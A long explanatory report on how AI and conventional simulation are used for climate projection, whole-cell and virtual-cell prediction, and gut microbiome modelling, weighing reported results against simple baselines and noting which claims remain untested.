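The planet warms by 2.4 °C if c is 0, by 3.3 °C if c is 0.4, and by 4.9 °C if c is 0.8. All three values of c lie within the range the UN's climate panel gave in 2021. A cloud effect of less than a watt per degree can therefore double the warming, and that effect depends on air movements far smaller than the cells of an ordinary climate model.

Weather forecasts barely test a model's ability to simulate climate. A model whose clouds reflect slightly too much sunlight can still forecast the next few days well, because the error has little time to build up. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) states that a lower error over a few days guarantees neither a realistic long-run climate nor the right response to greenhouse gases. The review recommends that developers test that response directly, for instance by checking how much warming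 a model simulates when carbon dioxide doubles.

### Kilometre-scale models

Ordinary climate models have cells roughly 100 km wide. Cells 1 km wide would let a model simulate thunderstorms directly instead of relying on a parameterization. It would need 100 times as many cells in each horizontal direction and, because the time step shrinks too, 100 times as many steps:

$$100 \times 100 \times 100 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

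A calculation that takes an hour at 100 km resolution would take 114 years at 1 km on the same computer, even with no extra vertical layers.

The highest reported speed for a global model with cells under 2 km is 205.7 simulated days per day, which Liang and colleagues reached with SD3 on a 1.5 km grid, using 24,576 GPUs. Klocke and colleagues reported 145.7 days per day for the German model ICON on a 1.25 km grid, a speed that *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON* (2026) describes as considerably faster than earlier models at the same spacing. By the cube rule, SD3 would manage about 119 days per day on ICON's grid. ICON also simulated a full ocean and the carbon cycle, while SD3 has a much simpler ocean, so ICON's result is arguably more impressive.

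Klocke and colleagues estimate that simulations of several decades start to become practical at about 300 simulated days per real day, and work on century-long variations at about 3,000. Slightly coarser grids can reach these speeds sooner. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) reports that the French weather service, Météo-France, has completed a 124-year global run at 2.6 km using about 2% of its annual computing budget. By the cube rule, the same run at 1.25 km would take about 18%. The model covers only the atmosphere, which greatly reduces the computation, but the result is strong evidence that long kilometre-scale runs are feasible without AI.

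The European Union's Destination Earth programme is building what it calls digital twins of the planet. Its climate twin runs three conventional models on grids of about 5 km, at around 0.6 simulated years per day. ECMWF describes plans to run all three from 1990 to 2050, which would take each model a little over three months at that speed. The programme aims to give planners local detail that 100 km cells can't provide. But measurements can't correct the simulation beyond the present day, so the twin's results for 2050 are an ordinary projection on a finer grid.

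Finer grids do not settle the cloud question either. Owen (2026) explains in *How Fine Can Global Storm Models Get?* that models with cells a few kilometres wide can produce "popcorn-like" rain, which is too intense and too localized, and that earlier studies estimated that simulating the inside of a thunderstorm requires a spacing of about 200 metres. Japanese researchers have now run a global model at 220 metres for eight simulated hours. By the cube rule, that spacing takes about 180 times as much computation as ICON's grid, so ICON would run slower than real time. Even at 220 metres, the model would still need formulas for droplets and ice crystals.

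### Hybrids and emulators in a warmer world

AI could avoid much of this computing, and developers have taken several approaches. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, combines a conventional solver that calculates how the air moves with a neural network that estimates the effects of clouds, radiation and turbulence in each column of air. It calculates rain as the water that evaporates or blows into a column and doesn't stay there as moisture, so the water budget balances by design.

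ACE, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a full emulator with no solver inside. It steps forward six hours at a time, much as FourCastNet does. NVIDIA's cBottle is a diffusion model that generates a snapshot of the weather from the sea temperatures and the date. Because it doesn't step forward in time, errors can't build up from one step to the next, but the snapshots are unrelated to one another. To make the weather change smoothly, the developers generate successive snapshots from similar noise, but Henn and colleagues don't expect this to produce the right dynamics.

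Henn and colleagues compared eight such models in the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Developers trained the models on ERA5 data up to 2014 and used them to simulate 1979 to 2024, giving them the observed sea temperatures and sea ice. They had to leave out carbon dioxide because it rose so steadily that a network could infer the date from it and memorize when each El Niño happened.

Most of the AI models came closer to ERA5's average climate than GFDL-CM4, a respected conventional model, though nobody had tuned GFDL-CM4 to ERA5. The differences showed up in a second test, in which the researchers made the whole ocean 2 °C or 4 °C warmer than it really was. Under these conditions, conventional models warm everywhere, and more over land than over sea.

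| Model | Type | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | hybrid | captured fairly well | close to the conventional model |
| DLESyM | step-by-step emulator | captured fairly well | close to the conventional model |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | step-by-step emulators | captured fairly well | warms, but land no more than sea |
| ACE2.1 | step-by-step emulator | too weak | sea warms too little, land cools |
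| cBottle-1.3 | snapshot generator | too weak | sea warms too little, land cools |
| MD-1.5 | emulator with monthly steps | too weak | sea warms too little, land cools |

A model can simulate the present climate well and still make the serious error of cooling the land when the ocean warms. An earlier version of ACE reproduced the historical warming, but it took carbon dioxide as an input. Henn and colleagues think the removal of that input probably explains the difference between the versions. The earlier version may have learned that years with more carbon dioxide are warmer without learning how a warm ocean heats the land.

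DLESyM has no solver and did about as well as the hybrids, so their physics may not be why they generalize. But DLESyM was working with a much smaller set of variables, and its training data ran 18 months into the test decade. No measurements exist for an ocean 4 °C warmer, so a good result in the last column only means agreement with another simulator. The test also supplied the sea temperatures, which a real climate projection has to calculate.

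A follow-up, *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026), found that emulators can match observations for the wrong reasons. Most simulate the observed cooling of the stratosphere, even though their inputs contain no reason for it. In some, the jet stream moves but the temperatures around it don't change as they should. One reproduces a regular cycle of stratospheric winds, but only in the years it was trained on. The emulators also disagreed with one another far more than conventional models do.

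Developers can respond in at least two ways. One is to change the training so that the network can't rely on shortcuts. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) hides some of the variables during training and removes the global average from the data. Together these changes made a new version of ACE more accurate on climates it hadn't seen.

The other approach is to include warmer climates in the training data. *EC-EarthFlow* (2026) emulates daily temperatures from 16 runs of a conventional climate model that cover 1950 to 2166. The emulator therefore doesn't have to extrapolate to 2080 temperatures, at least under the one emissions scenario in those runs. However, it learns the conventional model's projection for 2080, including the effects of how that model represents clouds, so it can reproduce that projection quickly but can't improve on it.

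NVIDIA has applied the same idea to kilometre-scale models, where it could save the most computing. In *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet*, Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained an emulator called STRATA on only 17 days of output from SCREAM, an American storm-resolving model. Little can travel far in one of STRATA's ten-minute steps (even sound covers only about 200 km), so the network can learn from patches of the globe 576 km wide. Every snapshot contains thousands of these patches, so 17 days provided enough training data.

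On 512 GPUs, STRATA simulates 741 days per day on a 4.9 km grid. It simulates 48 days per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.78 for SCREAM. At those rates, a century would take STRATA seven weeks and about 760 megawatt-hours, while SCREAM would use about 47,000 megawatt-hours. So far, though, Hu and colleagues have shown stable runs of 24 hours, with large-scale errors already growing by the end. A century is 36,500 times longer, and 17 days of data contain almost no information about how the climate changes.

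### What could arrive by 2028

Most of the predicted progress in weather simulation has already happened. Because AI models are faster, forecasters could run far larger ensembles. A thousand 15-day forecasts with FourCastNet 3 take about 17 GPU-hours, so a weather service could run that many instead of 50 and estimate the odds of a one-in-500 outcome. It would be wise to keep running the conventional model as well, for storms beyond anything in the training data.

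Climate modellers will probably have kilometre-scale runs spanning several decades under a few emissions scenarios, and emulators that turn them into thousands of simulated years. A city could use these to estimate how often a storm drain will overflow. Hybrids trained on kilometre-scale runs of warmer climates also seem achievable, and they would avoid some of the extrapolation that several AIMIP models failed at.

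Nobody will be able to confirm these projections by 2028. The planet warms by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 °C per decade, so two more years will bring about 0.05 °C of warming, less than a single El Niño can add. Past climates offer another check. The last ice age was several degrees colder than today, but the evidence comes from ice cores and sediments, which contain little information about clouds. Agreement between AI and conventional models on the cloud effect would be only moderately reassuring, because many of the AI models will have been trained on output from the conventional ones.

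## Simulating cells and organisms

Cells are harder to simulate than the climate. Physicists know the equations for moving air, and climate modellers mostly disagree about the parts too small to compute, such as clouds. The atoms in a cell obey the same laws as other atoms, but nobody has a set of equations for a whole cell that a computer could solve.

A gas is predictable from its temperature and pressure because its molecules are interchangeable. Du argues in *The Scientist and the Simulator* that cells can't be simplified this way. A typical human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules, which interact in 130,000 to 650,000 different ways, and a few particular molecules can determine whether the cell becomes cancerous.

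The other difficulty is missing numbers. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and then makes proteins from each RNA copy. If m is the number of RNA copies of one gene and p the number of its proteins, the simplest model is

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = a - \frac{m}{\tau_m}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = b\,m - \frac{p}{\tau_p}$$

Here $a$ is the number of RNA copies made per minute, $b$ is the number of proteins each copy yields per minute, and $\tau_m$ and $\tau_p$ are the average lifetimes of an RNA copy and a protein. The number of proteins settles at $a\,b\,\tau_m\,\tau_p$. If the cell makes an RNA copy every ten minutes, each copy lasts five minutes and yields four proteins a minute, and a protein lasts 100 minutes, there will be about 200 proteins. But if a biologist knows each of the four numbers only to within a factor of two, the answer could be anything from 13 to 3,200.

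For most genes, nobody has measured all four numbers in the cell type of interest. They aren't really constants either. Other proteins speed up or slow down the copying, so *a* depends on much of the rest of the cell, mostly in ways biologists haven't worked out.

### Protein shapes and movements

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, AI's greatest success in biology, predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks, without needing any rate constants. According to Du, it has done this for over 200 million proteins. Conditions were unusually good because the sequence largely determines the shape, and experimenters had spent half a century putting measured shapes into a public database. Comparing a protein's sequence across related species also gives hints about which parts of the protein touch.

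AlphaFold does replace one kind of experiment, because many biologists now start from its predicted protein shape instead of spending months determining one in the laboratory. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs.

Proteins work by moving, but a predicted shape doesn't show that movement. Molecular dynamics, the method behind the etching simulations, can simulate it atom by atom. Each step can cover only about 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond), because the lightest atoms vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds. For a protein surrounded by water, one GPU might compute 1,000 steps per second.

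| Event | Rough duration | Steps needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a protein shifts | 1 microsecond | 500 million | 6 days |
| A protein folds | 1 millisecond | 500 billion | 16 years |
| A tightly bound drug leaves its target | 1 hour | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 57 million years |

Adding GPUs gives only a limited speedup, because each time step depends on the result of the one before. Anton, a line of supercomputers built only for molecular dynamics, can simulate about 100 microseconds per day, so simulating one second would take about 27 years. Learned force fields, like the ones for plasma etching, can make the forces more accurate, but they don't allow much longer time steps.

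BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, skips the steps. It is a diffusion model, like the weather model GenCast, and it generates random shapes of a protein, each about as often as the real protein would take it. The researchers trained it on predicted structures, more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, and laboratory measurements of how stable proteins are. It therefore reproduces molecular dynamics faster and also partly corrects it.

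BioEmu produces thousands of protein shapes per hour on one GPU, with energy errors of around 1 kilocalorie per mole. How often a protein takes a shape depends exponentially on the shape's energy, so an error of that size changes the predicted odds about fivefold. If a pocket that a drug could fit into is open 10% of the time, the model might predict 2% or 36%. BioEmu also doesn't predict how quickly a protein changes from one shape to another, which determines how long a drug stays attached.

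### Assembling a cell from its parts

Simulating the whole life of a cell atom by atom is far beyond any computer, but researchers can build the starting state. They usually model JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome scientists reduced to little more than the cell needs to live and divide. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes how to assemble a model of the complete cell from particles that each represent several atoms.

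A newer model, in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, has about half the real cell's diameter and so about an eighth of its volume. It contains 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules. Merging atoms allows time steps perhaps ten times longer, but simulating the roughly 105 minutes the cell takes to divide would still require 3 × 10¹⁷ steps.

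To follow a cell through its life, modellers therefore leave out individual atoms and track the number of molecules of each kind. In 2012, Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford published the first such model of a whole organism, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. The model splits the cell's processes, such as metabolism, DNA copying and cell division, among 28 smaller models. Each runs separately for one simulated second. The program then combines the results, reallocates the cell's energy and materials, and repeats until the cell divides. Simulating one cell took about ten hours on a single processor, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes to divide.

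The team collected about 1,900 constants from over 900 publications, taking many of them from studies of other bacteria. The review *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that 128 simulated cells matched the measured doubling time, chemical composition and gene activity. This match is weak evidence that the model can predict cell behaviour, because the team had used measurements of the same quantities to set the constants.

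A better test was to delete each gene in the simulation and predict whether the cell would survive. The model was right 79% of the time. But earlier experiments had found that 382 of the 482 protein-coding genes were essential, so guessing "essential" every time would also have scored about 79%. The model still identified dispensable genes better than chance.

JCVI-syn3A is an even simpler subject, with 493 genes, according to *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*. Of these, 452 code for proteins. In 2019, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* assigned 143 of them to metabolism and transport, 212 to handling genetic information and 6 to processes such as cell division. The functions of the other 91, about a fifth of the protein-coding genes, were unclear, even though people had designed the cell to be as simple as possible.

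Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois published a model of the whole cell in 2022. The group had evidence for 98% of the enzyme reactions in the cell's metabolism, according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, but 30 essential genes still had no known function. A modeller can include the proteins these genes encode in the model's protein count, but can't simulate what they do.

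Chance matters a lot in a cell this small. In the one-gene example, cells have half an RNA copy on average, so about 60% of them have none at any moment. The group's program therefore uses ordinary rate equations only for plentiful small molecules. For genes and RNA, it picks a random waiting time until the next reaction, carries out that reaction, and repeats, so two simulated cells with the same starting state end up different, as real ones do.

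The 2022 model followed cells through a full cycle only by treating them as well mixed. When it tracked where molecules were, it covered just 20 minutes. The group's later four-dimensional model (three dimensions of space and one of time) covers the whole cycle, including chromosome copying and cell division. Simulating each cell takes several days on GPUs. The results agree with measurements of doubling time, RNA lifetimes, the number of ribosomes (which make proteins) and the progress of DNA copying. But the researchers used microscope images to guide how the cell changes shape, so the model doesn't predict those changes from the chemistry.

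Several days of computing per cell is tolerable, and a surrogate could probably reduce it a lot, but the surrogate would still depend on every guessed constant in the original model. Nobody is close to a mechanistic model of a human cell, which has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, compared with 452 in the minimal cell, and well over 100,000 times as many protein molecules.

### Learning how cells respond

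Researchers can try to learn how cells behave from experiments instead of working out the mechanism. In the usual experiment, called Perturb-seq, biologists turn one gene up or down in each of many thousands of cells, then count the RNA from every gene in each cell. Counting destroys the cell, so they can compare treated cells with untreated ones but can't measure the same cell before and after treatment.

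A "virtual cell" model takes the RNA counts of untreated cells and the name of a gene, and predicts the counts after that gene is turned up or down. Many developers first train a network on millions of untreated cells, typically by hiding some of the counts and having it fill them in. They then fine-tune it on Perturb-seq data.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such foundation models and two other networks with deliberately crude rules. One of their tests used leukaemia cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The crude rule simply adds the two separate effects:

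$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_{\text{untreated}}$$

The y's are logarithms of RNA levels, so if turning up gene A doubles the RNA from a third gene and turning up gene B triples it, the rule predicts that turning up both will increase it sixfold. The rule uses no data on gene pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error.

Adding the two genes' separate effects is hard to improve on because most pairs of genes don't interact much. Only about 4% of the measured effects differed detectably from the sum. But those exceptions are a large part of the reason for testing pairs, and the networks were no better at finding them than a rule that predicts no change from untreated cells. For most genes, three of the networks predicted the same RNA level regardless of which pair the experimenters had made more active.

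The results were similar when the networks predicted the effects of turning down single genes that had not been turned down in their training data. None of the networks was consistently more accurate than predicting the average of all the responses in that data. A simple linear model trained on Perturb-seq data from a different cell line made the best predictions. Training on data from millions of undisturbed cells barely helped.

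Wong, Hill and Moccia, at the drug company Pfizer, reached a similar conclusion in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established models across ten datasets. Defenders of the models reply that the result depends on how success is measured. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites newer tests in which foundation models do better on some measures, and considers the question open. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, which some developers deliberately exclude from training.

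### Two public contests

The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, began an annual contest in 2025 to settle such arguments with new measurements. The institute reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, published some of the results and asked teams to predict the rest. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three scores. The first measured whether a model could distinguish the effects of different genes, the second measured whether it identified which genes had changed, and the third measured its average error over all genes.

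Almost every model had a higher average error than the baseline. The scoring added no extra penalty for this, so the leading teams stopped trying to reduce that error. Some also noticed that exaggerating every predicted change raised the score for telling genes apart. After finding that AI alone didn't reliably beat statistical baselines, the winners combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The third-placed team used a statistical method based on summaries of earlier experiments. Arc concluded that models weren't yet consistently better than naive baselines.

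Arc made the task harder and more useful for 2026 (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Teams had to predict responses in cell types for which they had only untreated examples, because many medically important cells are difficult or impossible to experiment on. Teams could train on any other data. The final test covered 300 genes in each of three cell lines.

A team from the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Two independent researchers with no laboratory and no pretrained foundation model came second with 0.33, using a combination of 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The drug company Xaira came third with a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it also mixed the model's predictions with results from earlier experiments. Illumina (2026) attributes its win to its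 Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments.

All of the top five teams started from the known effect of turning down the same gene in another cell type, then adjusted it for the new one. They could do this because 298 of the 300 genes already had public results in two other cell lines. The contest therefore tested how well known effects carry over to a new cell type, and hardly tested genes that nobody had studied.

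Arc found that the adjustment was still poor. When experimenters turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The ten best models in the preliminary round predicted responses with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, so their predictions made the cell lines look much more alike than they are. The models also predicted far too many changes. Turning down one gene significantly changed 22 to 44 others in the preliminary experiments, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. The models did worst on a brain-tumour line in which turning down one gene typically changes about 100 genes.

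David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models don't yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line. Biologists can look up such a measurement without AI, so on this evidence virtual cells don't yet predict much better than existing methods.

### CellGemma

A Google DeepMind model published a few weeks after the contest is the best evidence that this could change. CellGemma learned from 564 million cells, and its developers then fine-tuned it on 15,905 different perturbations, including drugs and immune signals as well as changes to genes. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, explain how they dealt with the problem that a network can score fairly well by always predicting the average response. They subtract that average before training:

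$$\delta = y - \mu$$

where y is the measured response and μ the average one. CellGemma therefore has to learn what is particular to each drug, gene and cell type.

Repeated experiments don't agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for simply predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model that covers a similar range of perturbations. The gain was large for some unfamiliar drugs. In one collection, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the measured changes, compared with 0.26 for the average response. The gain was smaller on data from Arc's contest, which involved unfamiliar genes, where the correlations were 0.16 and 0.11.

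Some cancer treatments use engineered immune cells that attack any cell with a certain protein on its surface, but tumour cells with too little of the protein escape. Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells produce more of one such protein, then tested candidates in the laboratory. Some compounds increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

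None of the tested perturbations was in the training or evaluation data, so this was real prediction. The result fits the moderates' view that simulation will shorten the list of candidates and laboratory experiments will confirm them. A tougher test would compare CellGemma's candidates with an equal number chosen by specialists in that cancer.

Another Google DeepMind model, AlphaGenome 2, works on a narrower problem. It predicts how active the genes in a million-letter stretch of DNA will be in a given cell type. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that, at 90% precision, it finds twice as many of the DNA variants that change a gene's activity as earlier models do. Geneticists can use the model to decide which of a patient's many variants to investigate, but it doesn't simulate what the cell does next.

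Few of the people building virtual cells promise one by 2028. Arc wrote that it would be "pleasantly surprised" if anyone could reliably replace even this one kind of experiment across cell types in 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that a virtual cell would take roughly ten years. In October 2026, the research organisation Biohub and its partners committed $1.8 billion to data and tools for such models. According to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026), the US Department of Energy will spend its share over five years. Much of the data will therefore arrive after the 2028 deadline.

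### From cells to patients

Even a perfect prediction of RNA counts would not answer a doctor's main questions. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that entered the 2025 contest, calls RNA only a fingerprint of the cell's hidden state. Turbine wants developers to test whether virtual cells can predict final outcomes, such as whether a drug kills a tumour. It also thinks that models with relevant data can already approach the reproducibility of laboratory experiments for some perturbations.

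Simulating a patient also means modeling organs, an immune system, other illnesses and changes over years. Nobody can build such a simulation up from cells, but some narrow questions don't require it. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal tests of insulin pump control software. The simulator uses a small set of equations to model how sugar and insulin move through the body. It has 300 simulated patients, and the constants in their equations are based on measurements of real people.

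Simulation has therefore been replacing a kind of animal experiment for 18 years, without any AI. The conditions were favourable, as they were for Anandkumar's catheter. Developers cared mainly about blood sugar, which a sensor can measure all day, and insulin was a familiar drug. The pumps still went through clinical trials afterwards. A new drug could damage any organ, perhaps in a way no earlier drug has, and a simulator with a few equations for one organ can't rule that out.

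The law is no longer the main obstacle. In 2022 the US Congress removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals before human trials, and named computer models among the acceptable alternatives. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal safety tests the exception within three to five years (between 2028 and 2030), beginning with antibody drugs. However, the alternatives also include lab-grown human tissue and data from earlier use in people, so a fall in animal testing won't by itself mean that simulation has replaced it.

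Animal tests also set a low standard. Du notes that over 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials, so even a quite inaccurate simulator could predict some effects on people better than mouse tests do. To show this, developers would have to record predictions for new drugs and then wait for the trial results. Many trials that begin in 2027 won't report results before the end of 2028.

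## Simulating the microbiome

The human microbiome is the community of microbes that live in and on the body, most of them in the gut. Thousands of species live there, and their cells are about as numerous as the body's own, according to *AI and Robotics Accelerate Search for Better Gut Microbiome Therapies* (Kingery, 2026). The microbes break down fibre, help keep out dangerous bacteria and produce butyrate, a fatty acid that is very important for gut health.

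A useful simulator would predict which microbes persist, what they produce, and how both change after a new diet, a drug or a stool transplant. A doctor could then check whether a probiotic (a dose of live bacteria) is likely to take hold in a particular patient. Such predictions are difficult because the species compete for food and live on one another's waste, so the fate of one can depend on dozens of others. The problem still looks easier than simulating a human cell, because modellers can often represent a whole species by its population size and ignore most of what happens inside its cells.

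### Who helps and who harms whom

The generalized Lotka–Volterra model extends an old equation for predators and prey to any number of species:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big(r_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the population of species i, $r_i$ is its growth rate when nothing holds it back, and $a_{ij}$ is the effect of species j on that growth. The term $a_{ii}$ is normally negative, because a species eventually runs short of food or space.

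Suppose a resident species, A, has a growth rate of 1 per day and an effect of −1 on itself, so its population settles at 1 (in units of, say, ten billion cells per gram). A few cells of an invader, B, arrive with a growth rate of 0.5 per day. A's effect on B is −0.8, so B's net growth rate is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 per day, and it dies out. If an antibiotic cuts A's growth rate to 0.4, A's population settles at 0.4. B's net growth rate is then 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18 per day, and B spreads. This is roughly how antibiotics can let *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, colonise the gut.

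With 100 species, the model has 100 growth rates and 10,000 interaction terms, or 101 unknowns per species. Each pair of successive samples from one person gives one equation per species, so a probiotic trial that samples 20 people three times each gives only 40 equations per species.

In *Learning ecosystem-scale dynamics from microbiome data with MDSINE2*, Gibson, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected far more data. They gave human stool to nine germ-free mice, four from a healthy donor and five from a donor with ulcerative colitis, and took an average of 76 samples per mouse over 65 days. For each of 141 kinds of bacteria, the four mice with the healthy donor's microbes provided about 300 equations for 142 unknowns. That is enough in principle, but the measurements are noisy, and if two species always rise and fall together, nobody can tell which one affects a third. So the researchers disturbed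 the communities with a high-fat diet and two antibiotics. Their program also sorted the bacteria into 17 groups whose members share the same interactions, which cut the possible interactions from 19,740 to 272.

The program then forecast the whole experiment for a mouse that was not in its training data, given only that mouse's first measurement. It did better than two earlier ways of fitting the same equations. But the mice in each group had received stool from the same donor, so the new mouse's community was much more similar to those in the training data than a new patient's would be. In a separate test on artificial data with known interactions, the fitted interaction strengths had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with the true ones. That may be good enough for forecasting a familiar community, but predicting the effect of removing a species depends much more on getting the interactions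 right.

### Following the food

The Lotka–Volterra equations don't include what the microbes eat or produce. Flux balance analysis does. It starts from a list of the chemical reactions a microbe can carry out, which biologists work out largely from its genome, and looks for the reaction rates v that give the fastest growth subject to

$$S\,v = 0$$

The matrix S has a row for each chemical and a column for each reaction, and each entry is the number of molecules of that chemical that the reaction makes or uses up. Setting the product of S and the reaction rates to zero means that no chemical piles up inside the cell.

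Take an imaginary microbe with three reactions. One brings in sugar, one burns a sugar for two units of energy, and one builds new cell material from a sugar and three units of energy. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1\\0&2&-3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}v_{\text{in}}\\v_{\text{burn}}\\v_{\text{build}}\end{pmatrix}=0$$

If the diet supplies at most 10 sugars per hour, the fastest growth comes from burning 6 and building with 4. A real microbe has many more reactions and many possible ways to balance them, but the calculation is still quick. It also needs no rate constants, so it avoids the problem that defeats most cell models. But it assumes that the microbe grows as fast as it can and that conditions are steady, so it gives no timeline.

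AGORA is a library of such models for gut bacteria. Its first version covered close to 800 strains, according to *From taxonomy to metabolic output* (2021), and researchers now use a successor, AGORA2. A program called MICOM puts the models for one person's species into a shared gut, where they draw on the same diet and can eat each other's waste. MICOM accepts somewhat less than the maximum total growth and spreads it among more species, because maximizing the total could let a few efficient species take all the food. *Understanding the host-microbe interactions using metabolic modeling* (2021) describes an early use on Swedish people with and without diabetes, with 23 to 81 species-level models per person. One finding, reported in *MICOM* (2020), was that steady butyrate production requires both butyrate-producing bacteria and other bacteria that supply them with acetate.

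### Predicting which probiotics take hold

The best test of these models in real people comes from Quinn-Bohmann, Carr and Gibbons (2026), in *Metabolic modeling reveals determinants of prebiotic and probiotic treatment efficacy*. For each participant in two finished trials, they built a MICOM model from a stool sample taken before treatment, added the probiotic species, assumed a standard European diet, and predicted whether each species would grow. They then compared the predictions with measurements taken after 12 weeks.

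In the first trial, 21 people with type 2 diabetes took five species. The models correctly predicted whether a species would grow in a person in 89 of 105 cases, or 85%. One species grew in everybody and another grew in nobody, which accounts for 42 of the correct predictions. On the other three species, the models were right 75% of the time. Based on the published counts, always guessing the more common outcome for each species would have been right at least 92 times, compared with 89 for the models. But that method requires an earlier trial to show which outcome is more common, whereas the models worked mostly from genomes. The models therefore seem fairly good at predicting which species tend to grow, but this trial provides little evidence that they can predict which patients a species will grow in.

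In the second, harder trial, twenty people took a probiotic against *C. difficile*, and AGORA2 had models for only six of the probiotic's eight strains. The predictions were right in 92 of 120 cases, or 77%, but always guessing "no growth" would have been right in 74%. Of the 31 cases in which a species did grow, the models correctly predicted 16.

Quinn-Bohmann and colleagues also found that, in the diabetes trial, blood sugar improved more in people for whom the model predicted faster growth of *Akkermansia muciniphila*. The predicted growth accounted for 23% of the variation in improvement. Their simulations of 156 other people suggested that adding this five-species probiotic to a fibre supplement would usually lower butyrate production, and that the best treatment varies from person to person. Nobody has tested those suggestions, and the researchers call for trials in which the predictions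 are made beforehand.

Predicting amounts is harder still. *Mathematical models of the colonic microbiota* (2025) compared MICOM with laboratory fermentations of infants' stool and found only a weak correlation between predicted and measured acetate. Agreement was better for mostly plant-based foods, and the model correctly identified the samples that produced the most fatty acids overall. Microbiome Times' *A New Path Toward Microbiome-Informed Precision Nutrition* calls this kind of model a "digital twin" of gut metabolism, which is a generous term because the model is built from a single stool sample and not updated afterwards.

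### What machine learning adds in the laboratory

Some of the machine learning is a better way to fit the old equations. *gNODE* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) fits the Lotka–Volterra model with software made for neural networks, which helps when samples are few and far apart. The N stands for "neural", but the method learns only the growth rates and the interactions between species. Tan, Xue and colleagues tested it on simulated communities of 10 to 30 species and on two real experiments.

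Neural networks can also replace the equations. A recurrent network predicts a community's next state from its current one and keeps a memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't have to assume that one species always has the same effect on another. *Recurrent neural networks enable design of multifunctional synthetic human gut microbiome dynamics* (Baranwal, Clark and colleagues, 2022) applied this to synthetic communities, mixtures of known species grown together in the laboratory. The team built hundreds of these communities, measured how they changed, and used the network to design communities with a chosen chemical output, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Machine learning begins to understand the human gut* (2022).

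A neural network with no built-in biology can wrongly predict that a species will appear in a community that never contained it. *Integrating a tailored recurrent neural network with Bayesian experimental design* (2023) describes a network that rules out impossible predictions. On 95 communities drawn from 25 gut species, it predicted species populations and the levels of four chemicals better than an unconstrained network. The experiments lasted only 48 hours, so they don't show whether it can predict a probiotic's survival over the weeks it needs to last.

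The data also cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of microbes. *Learning functional groups in complex microbiomes* (2026) trained a network on one of the larger datasets, which has 1,850 combinations of 26 strains. Those strains can form 67 million combinations, and testing each one with different foods would multiply that number.

In *Designing fiber-gut microbiome interactions with active learning*, Connors, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used a model to choose experiments with 15 species and six kinds of fibre. After each batch of up to 390 conditions, they retrained the model and used it to pick new conditions that were either promising or informative. After five batches, they had found that the fibre inulin and two species that feed on it reliably produced a lot of butyrate with help from a third species, *Prevotella copri*. The results were still predictable when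 they added model-designed combinations to communities grown from human stool.

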